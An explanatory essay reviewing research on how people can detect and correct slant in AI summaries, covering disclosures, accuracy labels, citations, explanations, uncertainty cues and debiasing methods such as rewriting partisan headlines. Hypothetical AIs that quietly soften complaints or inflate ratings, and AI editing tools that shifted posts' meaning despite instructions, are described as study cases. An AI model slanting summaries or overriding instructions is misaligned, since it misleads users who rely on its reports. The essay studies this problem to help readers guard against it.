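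The difficulty of knowing how much to subtract does apply to AI advice. Deck and Tracy (2020) point out in *Keeping a Clean Reputation* that the estimators in the coin experiment expected inflated advice but badly underestimated the inflation. In the earlier example of an AI that adds 1 point to every camera's rating, a shopper who subtracts only a quarter of a point has an average squared error of 0.56, compared with 0.2 for one who subtracts the full point.

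Another experiment in Cain's dissertation tested warnings without real advisers. In it, 112 students answered questions such as the population of the United States after seeing a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. Some students read that the suggestion came from someone who wanted them to answer too high, or too low. Others read a vague warning or learned that the number was random. Answers followed the suggestions, and the warnings made no significant difference. However, only about 28 students saw each warning, and the direction stated in the warning often contradicted the suggestion.

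The timing of a disclosure may matter as well. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), people learned which products an AI was promoting only after they had chosen a book. The share who kept their book then fell by 1.2 percentage points in one group, which could be chance, and by 3.2 in another. Many may have liked the book anyway, so this doesn't prove that people ignored the disclosure. DiGiuseppe and Robison's warnings, which people read before the AI's arguments, had a larger effect.

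Loewenstein and colleagues describe one situation where disclosure did work. People gave biased advice less weight when they received unbiased advice at the same time, both were labeled, and the bias was obvious. Shoppers rarely have a summary they know is unbiased, and if they did, they would have little use for the biased one.

### Accuracy figures and quality labels

Information about an AI's accuracy barely changed how people revised their judgments in Kovach and colleagues' experiment. Such information may be more useful for choosing between systems.

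In *When Life Gives You AI* (2026), Erlei, Cau and colleagues asked 330 people to make 30 decisions about skin lesions, loan applications and hotel reviews that might be fake. For each decision, participants could answer themselves or let one of ten simulated AIs answer. Good AIs were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten were bad.

Some participants saw no information about the AIs, while others saw an accuracy label for each. All the good AIs had a high accuracy score, but so did a third of the bad ones, whose weakness was poor training data.

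The labels helped people avoid bad AIs but didn't change how often they used an AI. When three of the ten AIs were bad, participants with labels got about 1.2 more answers right out of ten than those without. When six were bad, they got about 0.8 more right. When nine were bad, the gain was about 0.3, which could be due to chance.

A high score was weaker evidence that an AI was good when bad AIs were common. With three bad AIs out of ten, eight had a high score and seven of those were good. With nine bad AIs, four had a high score and only one was good. Anyone who picked one of those four at random would be right only about 34% of the time.

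Another 30 participants also saw each AI's data quality, so they could identify the only good AI in the pool with certainty. They used an AI for only 57.7% of their decisions, even though Erlei and colleagues expected people to be right only about 55% of the time on their own. The researchers suggest that overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust might explain this.

A good label could increase the share of sound summaries a reader sees. If the reader in the opening example switched to an AI that wrote 85 sound summaries out of 100, they would judge 82 or 83 correctly, without getting any better at spotting distortion.

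But a single accuracy figure doesn't show whether an AI is slanted. For the AI described earlier that praised too many cameras, a more useful label would give separate figures for its praise (right 60% of the time) and its criticism (right 80% of the time).

### Citations and explanations

Citations and explanations differ from one answer to the next, so they could help readers tell good answers from bad ones. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested both in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025). They asked 308 Americans eight difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question came with an AI-generated answer, which was wrong half the time. Some answers included an explanation, three links, or both.

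The last column of the table applies the results to an AI that is right 70% of the time, assuming people would respond to it the same way.

| Theta's answer included | Agreement when Theta was right | Agreement when Theta was wrong | Correct answers if the AI were right 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | 53.6% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 59.9% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 60.9% |
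| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 62.9% |

When Theta gave only an answer, people agreed with it more often if the answer was wrong than if it was right. Kim and colleagues had deliberately chosen questions that most people get wrong, so the false answers probably sounded more plausible than the true ones.

Links helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. They raised agreement with right answers by about 6 percentage points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10. The increase for right answers, taken alone, could be due to chance, but the difference between the two effects was clear. Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta, whether it was right or wrong. In the last column, explanations still do nearly as well as links, because agreeing more often helps when an AI is usually right.

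Participants clicked on at least one link in about 26% of cases, and 189 of the 308 never clicked at all. When Theta was wrong, participants usually answered incorrectly even if they clicked. They were correct 37% of the time when they clicked, 24% when they had links but didn't click, and 19.5% when there were no links. Since people chose whether to click, those who did may have been more careful anyway.

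The study's conditions also made links more likely to help, because the researchers took them from a separate AI search tool and the pages were real, relevant and generally accurate. The links could therefore contradict Theta when it was wrong, and 45 participants wrote that they had rejected an answer for this reason. Others wrote that they found an answer more credible simply because it had links, which could be harmful when the links are poor.

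Chatbots also seem to provide links less often than they appeal to authority. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analysed 368,644 chatbot answers that users had replied to. Of these, 31.9% appealed to research, experts or some other authority, while only 1.33% included a web address. The true share with links may be higher, because the records don't always preserve the links users saw. Users questioned or disputed 28.7% of the answers, but the records don't show whether they were right to do so or whether they opened any links.

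### Contradictions and follow-up questions

Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent.

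The contradictions arose by chance in three questions, so something else about those questions may explain part of the difference. Even so, participants usually agreed with wrong answers that they could have caught by reading the explanation carefully. Contradictions also do little to help readers detect slant, because a summary that mentions only praise can be consistent.

Questioning the AI further may not help much either. In a smaller study, Kim and colleagues had 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT, then try again using follow-up prompts, such as asking it to explain why it might be wrong. Participants gave the same answer in 44 of 47 cases. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8. The sample is too small to rule out a benefit, but the results suggest that a longer conversation can make someone surer of an answer without making it more accurate.

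### Evidence next to the answer

Putting evidence on the same page saves readers some of the effort of opening links. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) had 208 people evaluate a fact-checking AI. Each person saw eight claims, for example that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. For each claim, the AI gave a verdict of true or false and its certainty as a percentage. Participants could click to open two short passages of evidence, then had to choose between using the verdict and doing more research.

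The researchers randomly assigned participants to see explanations of the verdict, explanations of the AI's uncertainty, or no real explanation. The AI was wrong about half of the claims.

| Type of explanation | Used the verdict when it was right | Used the verdict when it was wrong | Opened all the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
| Reasons for the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |
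| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |

All three groups told right verdicts from wrong ones about equally well. If the AI had been right 70% of the time, they would have made the appropriate choice in 70 to 71% of cases. The explanations therefore did not help participants tell right verdicts from wrong ones, although participants considered them helpful.

Participants who saw explanations were much less likely to open all the evidence. This doesn't seem to have hurt their judgment, perhaps because the explanations included quotes from the evidence. An explanation that misrepresented the evidence might do more harm if it also discouraged people from checking.

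All but three participants opened some evidence, and people reported using it in 67.8% of their decisions, more than any other information. The evidence attracted far more interest than Theta's links did. But the experiment can't show how much it improved people's judgment, because everyone had access to it.

The task may also have affected how people used the AI. In a trial run, people who only had to judge whether claims were true often read the evidence and ignored the AI. The researchers then changed the question to whether to use the AI's verdict, and set a five-minute limit per claim.

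People who trusted the AI more reported using the evidence less (a correlation of −0.29) and the explanations slightly more (0.26). One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed." These correlations can't show whether distrust led people to use the evidence or using the evidence led them to distrust the AI.

The positive correlation of 0.425 between trust and agreement with an AI, mentioned earlier, comes from this experiment and may be wrong. The paper also reports a negative correlation within each of the three groups. Average trust and average use of the verdicts hardly differed between the groups, so the overall figure and the group figures are very unlikely to both be right.

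*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis that includes the same experiment, adds that participants used the AI's verdict in 50% of the cases where they relied on evidence and 64% of those where they didn't. The thesis doesn't report these figures separately for right and wrong verdicts. The evidence may have helped people reject wrong verdicts, or people who were already suspicious may have consulted it more and rejected more verdicts, right or wrong.

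### Expressions of uncertainty

An AI can also indicate which of its answers deserve more doubt. Suppose a phrase such as "I'm not sure" makes the reader in the opening example 40 percentage points less likely to accept a summary. If the AI adds the phrase to half of the distorted summaries and a tenth of the sound ones, the reader's correct judgments rise from 75 to 78. If it adds the phrase to half of both kinds, correct judgments fall to 67, as with the general warning.

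Warren and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues in which phrases expressing uncertainty reduced overreliance on AI. But Wu and colleagues found that people also moved away from correct answers somewhat more often when the AI used uncertain language.

In the fact-checking experiment, participants used the AI's verdict in 62.6% of cases when its stated certainty was above 50%, and in 46.5% when it was lower. Relying more on the more certain verdicts couldn't have helped them, because the researchers had chosen claims for which certainty was unrelated to accuracy. Participants had no way of knowing that, and the same behavior would have been sensible with a well-calibrated AI.

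Biswas and Lin looked at how users replied to chatbots that expressed uncertainty. Of the 11 features they examined, only uncertainty was clearly associated more with users asking for support than with users disputing the answer. The association was small, and asking the same chatbot for confirmation isn't an independent check.

How unsure an AI sounds is probably a better guide to random error than to slant. An AI summarizing camera reviews may hedge about the battery if the reviews barely mention it, but it can consistently soften complaints without ever sounding unsure.

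### Deciding first and learning from feedback

Some systems ask people for their own judgment before showing them the AI's answer, a technique known as cognitive forcing. According to Biswas and Lin, earlier research suggests that it can reduce overreliance but takes effort. We don't know whether it also makes people reject sound advice more often. In several of the experiments described earlier, participants answered first and then relied too little on a good AI. Those experiments had no comparison group that saw the advice first, so we can't tell whether answering first was the cause.

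Deciding before reading the summary is also difficult for someone who knows nothing about the subject. A shopper who can't yet judge a camera could instead write down a few questions, such as how well it works in poor light and how often it breaks. The shopper is then more likely to notice if the summary doesn't mention breakages. These experiments didn't test this approach, but it has some support from Enke, who found that reminding people to think about hidden numbers halved their neglect of them.

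Feedback has had mixed results. In the coin experiment, participants learned the true value of each of the last three jars. Estimators earned an average of $1.35 per round with feedback and $1.64 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants in Erlei and colleagues' experiment learned after each of 30 decisions whether the answer was right. Those without labels still overestimated the number of bad AIs when there were few and underestimated it when there were many. But they faced a new set of AIs every time, so they couldn't learn about any particular one.

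Loewenstein and colleagues cite a study by Koch and Schmidt suggesting that many rounds of feedback may teach people to respond properly to disclosed bias, but doubt that this is practical in most real situations, where bias is hard to identify and people have few chances to learn from experience.

### Checking for omissions

Citations don't reveal omissions, and may even make them more harmful. Suppose a camera summary links each of its five favourable statements to a genuine review, but omits that 5% of reviewers had a shutter fail. A shopper who opens all five links may then trust the summary more.

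Evidence shown next to the answer has the same weakness if the AI chooses it. Warren and colleagues warn that selective evidence could be highly persuasive. Their participants seemed fairly alert to evidence taken out of context, but each claim came with only two short passages. The researchers had also removed the source names, and some participants treated statistics as a sign of quality without knowing where the numbers came from.

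To detect slant, the shopper needs evidence beyond what the AI selected. Reading a few reviews at random can reveal a large slant but will often miss a rare fault. If 5% of reviews mention the shutter, a shopper who reads ten at random has a 40% chance of seeing one that does, and would need to read 45 for a 90% chance. Searching the reviews for "shutter" or "broke", or reading the one-star reviews first, would be much quicker.

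Knowing the direction of the slant helps most here. A shopper who knows that an AI softens complaints can go straight to the complaints instead of guessing how much to adjust for the softening. Those reviews will make the camera look worse than it is, so the shopper should use them to find out what can go wrong, and the full set of reviews to judge how often it does.

### The cost of checking

Checking a summary's sources uses up time that people read the summary to save. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, participants spent an average of 2.11 minutes on a question and answered 60.1% correctly when they clicked on a link, compared with 1.08 minutes and 49.2% when they didn't. If the differences were due entirely to clicking, each additional correct answer took about nine extra minutes. That may be worthwhile for a question about medication but not for one about a camera strap.

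Checking takes less time overall if readers use it to learn about the AI instead of verifying every summary. The shopper in the earlier example thinks an AI adds about 1 point to its ratings but is unsure of the exact slant, with a variance of 0.75. This shopper's average squared error is 0.5. Comparing one summary with the full set of reviews would reduce the error for later summaries to about 0.30, and comparing four would reduce it to about 0.24. Knowing the slant exactly would reduce it only to 0.2, so most of the benefit comes from the first few checks.

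This calculation assumes that the AI adds about the same amount to every camera's rating. The shopper should also randomly choose which summaries to check instead of favouring unwelcome ones as CNTI's interviewees tended to do. After an update to the AI, the shopper would need to check a few summaries again.

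## Changing the summary itself

Readers would have less to check if producers removed the slant before anyone read the summary. None of the 18 methods that Alessa and colleagues tested did this reliably. The table lists four other corrections, all of which still allow some distortion.

| Correction | What it holds fixed | What can still be distorted |
|---|---|---|
| Cover each view in proportion to the source | Coverage | Tone, order and how serious a rare problem seems |
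| Quote both sides | The wording of the quoted passages | The choice of quotes and how common each view seems |
| Show several independent summaries | The source, while coverage and tone vary | Anything the summaries have in common |
| Instruct the model to be neutral | Tone, if the model complies | Coverage and the strength of the source's claims |

### Covering views in proportion

Suppose 80 of a camera's 100 reviews praise its pictures, 15 complain about the battery and 5 report that the shutter failed. A proportional summary of 100 words would spend about 80 words on the pictures, 15 on the battery and 5 on the shutter. That would keep the shutter from being left out, but five words may be too few for the fault that matters most to a buyer. It helps to state how common a problem is instead of conveying it through length, as in "5 of 100 reviewers had the shutter fail", which takes only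 eight words.

*Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) includes a guide for scoring summaries of reviews. Graders separately check how completely a summary covers the reviewers' opinions, how common it makes each opinion seem, and whether it includes opinions that no review supports.

A perfectly proportional summary can still open with the praise, or describe the people with broken shutters as "a few unlucky buyers". It also reproduces any slant in the source. If 20 of the 100 reviews are fake, those 20 get a fifth of the space. If the system counts words instead of reviews, they get about a quarter, assuming the average lengths Zhai and Ching found.

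Wang and colleagues suggest letting shoppers, reviewers and sellers challenge a summary that misrepresents the reviews. Sellers would have a motive to challenge even fair criticism, so the platform would need to check each challenge against the reviews.

### Quoting both sides

Quotes preserve the source's wording and show who holds the opinion. Copilot would have been accurate about NATO if it had quoted the Czech politician instead of stating the opinion as fact.

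Quoting one buyer from each side makes a view held by 95 buyers look as common as a view held by 5. The AI can also favor one side by quoting an articulate fan and a confused critic. Stray and colleagues included answers that presented both sides of political issues, and noted that the two sides might still not approve of these answers equally. People on one side might feel that the AI had picked weak arguments for their position, or might like AI less in general.

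### Sounding balanced

Suppose 80 people in an online discussion oppose a ban and 20 support it. A summary might state that some commenters support the ban because it would save lives, while others oppose it because it would eliminate jobs. Each part is true, and the summary sounds balanced, but it misrepresents the discussion because it omits that opponents outnumber supporters four to one.

Govers, Sew and colleagues (2026), in *Narratives and Perspectives*, found that AI summaries can create this impression. They had 144 people read simulated political discussions and tested two kinds of summary. One described the arguments in words, and the other gave the percentages of commenters who agreed and disagreed. According to CHI 2026 map's review of the study, also titled *Narratives and Perspectives*, GPT-4.5 generated the discussions, which resembled Reddit threads and were either civil or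 toxic.

The written summaries made polarised discussions seem more balanced than they were, and people changed their opinions less as a result. The percentages moved people further towards the majority view than the comments alone did.

It's hard to tell which readers ended up with better-judged opinions. If most buyers report that a camera works, that's good evidence that it does, but opposition from most commenters is much weaker evidence that a ban is a bad idea. Commenters also aren't a random sample of the public, so someone could learn the exact percentages and still give them too much weight. The written summaries may have kept some people from following the majority by giving them a false impression of what commenters thought.

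Summaries can also change the discussions they describe. *AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement* (Heseltine, Bail and colleagues, 2026) found in two experiments on simulated social media that AI summaries improved the quality of people's comments but also made the comments more similar to the summaries. If an AI later summarises the same discussion again, its source will include comments influenced by the earlier summary.

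### Showing several summaries

A shopper who reads three summaries by different AIs can average out some of their slants. In an earlier example, the shopper's uncertainty about one AI's slant had a variance of 0.75, the noise had a variance of 0.25, and the average squared error was 0.5. Suppose that the AIs share part of their slant, with a variance of 0.25, while the rest, with a variance of 0.5, differs independently from one AI to another. For an average of several AIs:

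uncertainty = shared slant + (individual slant + noise) / number of AIs

average squared error = uncertainty / (1 + uncertainty)

With three AIs, the uncertainty is 0.25 + 0.75/3 = 0.5, and the error falls to 0.33. Three summaries from the same AI would reduce it only to 0.45, and three different AIs would do no better if they shared all of their slant. The benefit depends on how much the AIs' slants differ, and in the political tests described earlier, most of the models leaned the same way. Different AIs would also share any slant that comes from the source, such as fake reviews.

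The calculation assumes that readers weight the summaries equally. But in Gentzkow and colleagues' model, readers give more weight to whatever fits their own impressions. In the Amazon experiment, summaries also had more influence when people read them first. Showing the summaries in random order would stop one AI from always having that advantage, but each reader would still see one of them first.

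Disagreements between summaries may be more useful than their average. If two summaries praise the shutter and a third mentions failures, the shopper knows which reviews to look for.

### Telling the model to be neutral

The simplest way to correct bias in a summary is to instruct the model, but models don't always follow instructions. The Oxford Internet Institute describes a 2026 study by Stratis Tsirtsis and colleagues in which AI editing tools systematically shifted the direction of people's social media posts on contested topics, even when instructed to preserve the meaning.

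A model that follows instructions can also cause problems. *News Customization with AI* (Chopra, Haaland and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of making a sentence less opinionated. The original states that the government's reckless spending has caused an unsustainable rise in the national debt and put the economy at risk. The rewrite states only that the government's spending has increased the national debt. This removes the loaded word "reckless", but also the warning about the economy. If the source is an economist's article about that warning, the neutral version omits the article's main point.

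### Rewriting partisan headlines

*Can AI Debias the News?* (Feroz and Kunst, 2026) tested in two preregistered experiments whether neutral wording makes people more receptive to news from the other political side. The researchers took ten opinion headlines, each with a short description, from the left-leaning American broadcaster MSNBC. Conservatives had trusted these ten the least out of 20 in a preliminary test. OpenAI's o3-mini, a model from early 2025, then rewrote them.

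In the first experiment, the model could only replace emotive words with milder ones. In the second, it could also rephrase whole sentences and had to use a conservative style of communication. Both sets of instructions prohibited adding or removing facts. One headline changed as follows.

| Version | Headline |
|---|---|
| Original | "Trump's new attack on the Civil Rights Act is a license to discriminate" |
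| Milder words | "Trump's new criticism of the Civil Rights Act is a permission to discriminate" |
| Rephrased | "Trump's recent stance on the Civil Rights Act viewed as permitting discrimination" |

The first experiment had 176 Republican participants, and the second had 176 Republicans and 172 Democrats. Each person saw all ten headlines, each randomly shown in its original or rewritten form. They used seven-point scales to rate how trustworthy each headline was, whether it told the whole story, and whether they would consider its point of view. At the end, they rated each headline's bias against their own side from 0 to 6.

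The researchers also had o3-mini simulate each participant, using details such as age, gender and trust in the media. The table shows how rewriting changed the ratings given by real and simulated conservatives.

| Rating | Milder words: people | Milder words: simulated | Rephrased: people | Rephrased: simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias against conservatives | −0.09 | −0.44 | −0.38 | −0.96 |
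| Trustworthiness | +0.05 | +0.27 | +0.41 | +0.50 |
| Tells the whole story | −0.01 | +0.25 | +0.19 | +0.48 |
| Willingness to consider the view | +0.04 | +0.29 | +0.32 | +0.53 |

Replacing words had no detectable effect on people. A separate group of 100 conservatives saw both versions side by side and rated the milder one as slightly less biased (59.4 out of 100, compared with 63.1), but ordinary readers see only one version.

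Rephrasing had modest effects on all four ratings among conservatives. In the preliminary test, the headlines' average trust ratings ranged from 3.4 to 4.0, so an increase of 0.4 would bring a typical headline to about the middle of the scale. Democrats didn't object to the rephrased headlines and trusted them about 0.15 points more than the originals.

The simulated conservatives responded more strongly than the real ones on every rating. With both parties combined in the second experiment, the simulated readers clearly overestimated the effect on bias and completeness, but the differences for trust and willingness could be due to chance. Five other OpenAI models also predicted benefits from milder words that people didn't show. Newer models were no better, and GPT-5 overestimated the most on three of the four ratings in the second experiment.

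The simulations also wrongly predicted that rephrasing would work best on people who identified strongly with their political side. In fact, strength of identification made no clear difference, and rephrasing worked best on people with little trust in the media. A company that tested its summaries only on simulated readers could mistakenly think it had solved a problem that its customers still noticed.

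In the second experiment, the model wrote in a style meant for conservatives, so the results don't show that people prefer neutral wording. They also don't show that rewriting improves people's judgment, because Feroz and Kunst didn't select headlines for their accuracy. They warn that the same method would make people more receptive to false claims. Rephrasing, like the explanations in the experiment with Theta, may make people more willing to accept a text whether or not it is right.

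### Letting readers choose

Producers could also let readers choose how their news is presented. Chopra and colleagues built an app that used GPT-4o to summarise articles from the Associated Press news agency and rewrite each summary in several styles. In the main experiment, 3,478 Americans downloaded the app and received $1 for each day they read at least three articles, for up to ten days.

Some participants could use sliders to make the news more entertaining, simpler, more positive or more negative. About half of them could also choose a liberal or conservative version, while the other half could choose one called "Facts Only". The table shows how they divided their reading time.

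| Version | Group with political versions | Group with "Facts Only" |
|---|---|---|
| Regular (the default) | 37% | 18% |
| Liberal | 17% | – |
| Conservative | 8% | – |
| Facts Only | – | 46% |
| All other versions | 38% | 36% |

People who could choose a political slant spent most of their reading time on versions without one, and "Facts Only" was the most popular choice in both parties when it was available. When people did choose a slanted version, it was usually their own side's. Democrats spent 24% of their time on the liberal version and Republicans 25% on the conservative one. Few people used the sliders to see the other side's view.

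Some people asked for more slant toward their own views, but more people asked for less slant. The experiment didn't let anyone choose between "Facts Only" and their own side's version, so some people who selected "Facts Only" might have preferred a version that agreed with them.

The name "Facts Only" may have added to that version's appeal. Each person in a comparison group read a single version throughout, without knowing which one it was or that others existed. After the payments for daily reading ended, those with the "Facts Only" version accounted for 21% of the group's reading time, only slightly more than the 17% expected if all six versions had been equally popular. However, these people could change how much they read but not which version, so their reading time is a weak measure of what they would have chosen.

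Choosing a style didn't change which events the app covered. An automated check found that the rewritten versions kept 96.5% of the main facts in the regular version. But the regular version was itself an AI summary, so the check couldn't detect what it had left out. Versions with the same facts can also leave different impressions. In one of the researchers' examples, a conservative version might state that inflation is still above its target, and a liberal one that it is well below its peak.

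People who could choose a style were more satisfied with the news, by 0.19 standard deviations with "Facts Only" and 0.09 with the political versions. They also considered the app more accurate and trustworthy, but they didn't know measurably more about current events than the comparison group. Political polarisation didn't change either. The experiment didn't test whether people became worse at noticing errors.

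The participants had all wanted to try an AI news app, so they may have been more open to AI rewriting than most people. They also made deliberate choices, whereas a company could choose for them based on what keeps them reading. Capozza, Haaland and colleagues (2026) point out in *News Consumption in the Digital Age* that whether personalised news benefits readers depends on how closely companies' goals match what readers want.

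### Who decides what is neutral

These corrections raise the question of what a neutral summary is. One answer is that it should be faithful to its source, so a summary of an angry article should convey the anger, because the reader is using the summary in place of the article. This standard doesn't depend on what readers like, but someone still has to decide which parts of the source matter most.

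Stray and colleagues instead call an answer neutral if people on opposite sides of an issue approve of it equally. This definition doesn't require an impartial judge, and it seems achievable. On each of the 20 issues in their study, at least one AI answer had an approval score above 0.60 from both sides. But approval doesn't guarantee accuracy, and the study's answers responded to political questions and had no single source to be faithful to.

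The two standards can conflict in summaries. The original headline about the Civil Rights Act accuses Trump of giving businesses a licence to discriminate, while the rephrased one reports only that some people see his position that way. The rephrased description also says that the White House intends to simplify hiring regulations, a purpose the original doesn't mention.

Across the ten headlines, rephrasing increased trust on both sides and narrowed the gap between them by about 0.2 points, but it often made the headlines less faithful to the originals. When another group of conservatives compared the two versions, they thought the factual claims had changed in 38.1% of cases, compared with 24.0% for the versions with milder words.

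Feroz and Kunst report that their results held after adjusting for how similar in meaning each pair of headlines was. But the adjustment gave both versions of a headline the same score, so it can't measure how much of the extra trust came from changes in meaning.

The better standard depends on what the reader wants to know. Someone interested in what the columnist argued needs the accusation without any softening, but a summary of the executive order itself would be more useful for learning what the policy does. A summary of the column could also preserve the claim and make its source clear by stating that an MSNBC columnist accuses Trump of giving businesses a licence to discriminate. Conservatives might still trust that summary no more than they trusted the original.
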